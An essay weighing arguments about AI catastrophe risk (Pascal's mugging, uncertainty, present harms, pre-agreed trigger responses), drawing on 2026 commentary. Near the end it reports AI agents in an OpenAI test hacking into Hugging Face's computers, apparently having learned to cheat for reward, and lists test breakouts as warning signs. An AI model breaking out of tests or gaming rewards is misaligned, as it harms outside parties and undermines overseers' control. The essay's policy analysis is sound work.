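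The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow sees the same reasoning in warnings about AI. In Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), he describes a debate in which Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of current AI methods, repeatedly insisted that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible things made it wildly irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow asks how anyone would know they had lost such a bet. He says people have already spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to build a god, and that Sam Altman wants another two or three trillion.

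This is a good question for investors, but it isn't a good objection to Bengio, who wants to spend money on protection from such an AI. Someone who buys fire insurance "loses" every year the house doesn't burn down, and can decide each year whether to renew. Doctorow is still right that people who call for precautions should say what would make them stop.

The comparison with a mugging also gets much weaker when the probability is several per cent. According to New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI*, the median expert in a 2023 survey gave a 5% chance that superintelligence, if achieved, will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment within a century. At 5%, a precaution that prevents a tenth of the loss is worthwhile if the full loss is more than 200 times the precaution's cost. The loss can be that large without counting trillions of unborn people, since even a 1% chance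 of killing the eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million deaths on average.

Critics can fairly call these percentages guesses, since long-range forecasts have a poor record. But even if a guess of 5% were fifty times too high, the risk would still be 1 in 1,000, which is far higher than 1 in 10 quadrillion. The objection to acting on tiny probabilities still applies fully to anyone who says that a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would justify stopping AI. People can just as easily imagine a one-in-a-trillion chance that stopping AI would cause extinction, and no evidence could show which chance is larger.

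The problem can return when one person decides what to do, because an individual's effect is tiny even if the danger is not. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint in a pub and appeals to the minute chance that an everyday action will change humanity's future. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* answers that working to reduce such dangers is much like voting, which few people regard as a mugging. Suppose the danger is 5% and one career removes a ten-millionth of it. That career saves 40 of today's eight billion people on average, and 100,000 such careers would together remove 1% of the danger. The comparison with voting holds if there is good evidence that the work helps at all. Safety researchers may lack that evidence for a given line of research, whereas voters know that votes decide elections.

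### "Nobody knows"

The opposite mistake is to treat ignorance as a reason to carry on as before. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander describes this as arguing that the situation is completely uncertain and "Therefore, it'll be fine." He accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of reasoning this way about AI.

Cowen's defenders could make the better argument that uncertainty counts against any particular risk, which is how a commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* reads him. Uncertainty does count against any one detailed story, but the chances of all the harmful ones have to be added together. If AI could cause a disaster in ten mutually exclusive ways, each with a 1% chance, the chance of a disaster is 10%.

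Ignorance about dates doesn't justify waiting either. Someone who has no idea when AI will take over AI research, except that it will happen within fifty years, might treat every year as equally likely. That gives a 10% chance within five years and 20% within ten. To put the chance within ten years below 1%, she would need evidence that the early years are much less likely than the later ones.

People can say "nobody knows" without making this mistake. Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) says nobody knows whether AI will become an agent of mass destruction and scorns "hypotheticals stacked on hypotheticals", but it still asks why cooperation with China isn't a bigger consideration.

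Carrying on as usual despite a forecast of catastrophe can be sensible for one person but foolish for a government. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, investors pushed them 17% above the offer price. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) calls this both perverse and sensible. If the fears are overblown, the investors make money, and if the fears are right, money won't matter. This is Pascal's wager in reverse, and it works for a small investor because the purchase has almost no effect on the danger. A government can affect the danger, so it can't reason the same way. The wager also leaves out the outcomes between success and extinction. If AI destroyed many jobs but killed nobody, for example, savings would matter even more than they do now.

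### Harms that already exist

Many critics, including the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, think that planning for an imagined future distracts governments from what companies do now. Prospect lists harms that don't depend on AI becoming more powerful, such as intellectual property theft, job displacement and the hidden harm to the people who prepare data. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers whose executives met in New York in December 1953. He argues that AI companies flood the debate with potential future risks, whereas the cigarette makers responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research.

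Concentrating on extinction can also distort how people think about other disasters. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* cites a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND that ruled out nuclear war as a way for AI to cause extinction because there are too few usable warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions. The article doesn't accept that AI systems act on motives of their own, but it does argue that criminals and governments could do terrible damage with them. Talking Points Memo's *Monitoring the AI Apocalypse* likewise describes extinction as a distraction from lesser disasters, and calls for more oversight of AI companies.

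The distraction is a real harm, and it belongs in C. If a parliament spends time on a law against a future danger when it would otherwise have passed a privacy law, C includes the loss of privacy. But attention isn't fixed, and alarm about extinction may also lead people to ask for the first time what the companies are doing. Critics would have a stronger case if they could show which laws or budgets lost out.

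Some measures help with both kinds of harm. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) recommends building institutions that reduce existing risks and are ready for new ones. If companies had to report serious accidents, for example, regulators could help the people affected now and would learn early about more dangerous behaviour. Suppose such a rule costs 1 and brings benefits worth 0.8 even if AI never advances further. Its net cost is 0.2, which lowers the threshold in the first row of the table from 10% to 2%. If the present benefits were worth more than 1, the rule would be justified even for someone who gave the forecast no chance.

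Doctorow makes an offer along these lines. He and Bengio both want digital services that the public can inspect and no single company controls. Doctorow would use them against today's corporations first, then help Bengio fight a dangerous AI if one still threatened. The offer is generous, but the order works only if AI develops slowly. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, there won't be time to finish the first fight before the second. Other measures serve only one side, so people still have to argue about them separately. A pause in training larger models does little for artists whose work the companies have already used, and a ban on biased hiring software does little to control an automated laboratory.

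### Plans for early and late arrival

When people can't agree on a probability, they may still agree to find out more. Suppose the chance of harm is 8%, just below the 10% threshold for taking a precaution. A study has a one-in-four chance of raising the estimate to 20% and otherwise lowers it to 4%, which averages 8%. At 20%, the precaution would cost 1 and save 2 on average, a gain of 1. A one-in-four chance of that gain makes the study worth up to 0.25, even though the precaution isn't worth taking yet.

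Delay can destroy this advantage. If the precaution would prevent only a twentieth of the loss once the study is finished, instead of a tenth, it would save just 1 even at 20%, and the study would have been a waste of money. Investigating first makes sense when the answer will come soon or the precaution will still work later. Otherwise people should prepare while they investigate, as American officials could have done in 1976 by making the flu vaccine and storing it.

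Reversible steps also make disagreement easier to accept. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser (2026), in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, want humility and continuous learning to guide the rules. One way to do this is to give a law an expiry date, so its supporters have to make their case again. Expiry dates matter most for emergency powers, since New Humanist warns that frightened democracies may suspend freedoms and regret it once the fear fades. But doing nothing can also be irreversible, because a company can't take back a model it has published for anyone to download.

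Vernor Vinge advises planners to prepare for several scenarios and watch for symptoms of each. Zvi Mowshowitz would call one of the resulting plans bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, because superintelligence might arrive that year. He would also call a plan bad if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. A government whose AI safety institute won't be ready until 2032 fails the first test, and a student who drops out of medical school to spend her savings before the end of 2027 fails the second. The student could stay in medical school and spend some of her time learning about AI, which would leave her reasonably well off either way.

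Symptoms are of little use if everyone interprets them afterwards to suit what they already believed. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. Some people saw a step towards AI escaping human control. Breakthrough Journal's authors saw agents that had learned to cheat because training rewarded it, in a badly secured test with the usual safeguards switched off. Both descriptions could be accurate, and neither settles what OpenAI or the government should do the next time. It would help if people agreed on the response beforehand, as in these examples:

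| Sign | Response to agree on now | When to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers find that progress has doubled in speed at several companies | Every leading company gives independent evaluators permanent access | The pace stays near its old level for a year |
| AI agents complete week-long research projects four times out of five | A person must approve every large training run and every change to the safeguards | Independent tests show that the agents keep to their instructions |
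| Agents break out of a test and attack outside computers | The company stops similar tests | Outside experts have checked the repairs |
| None of these happens by the end of 2028 | The government moves emergency money to slower problems, such as retraining workers | One of the other signs appears |

A forecaster and a sceptic can both accept such a list. The forecaster expects the first three rows to apply soon, while the sceptic expects never to have to act on them. Either should find it hard to explain refusing it.
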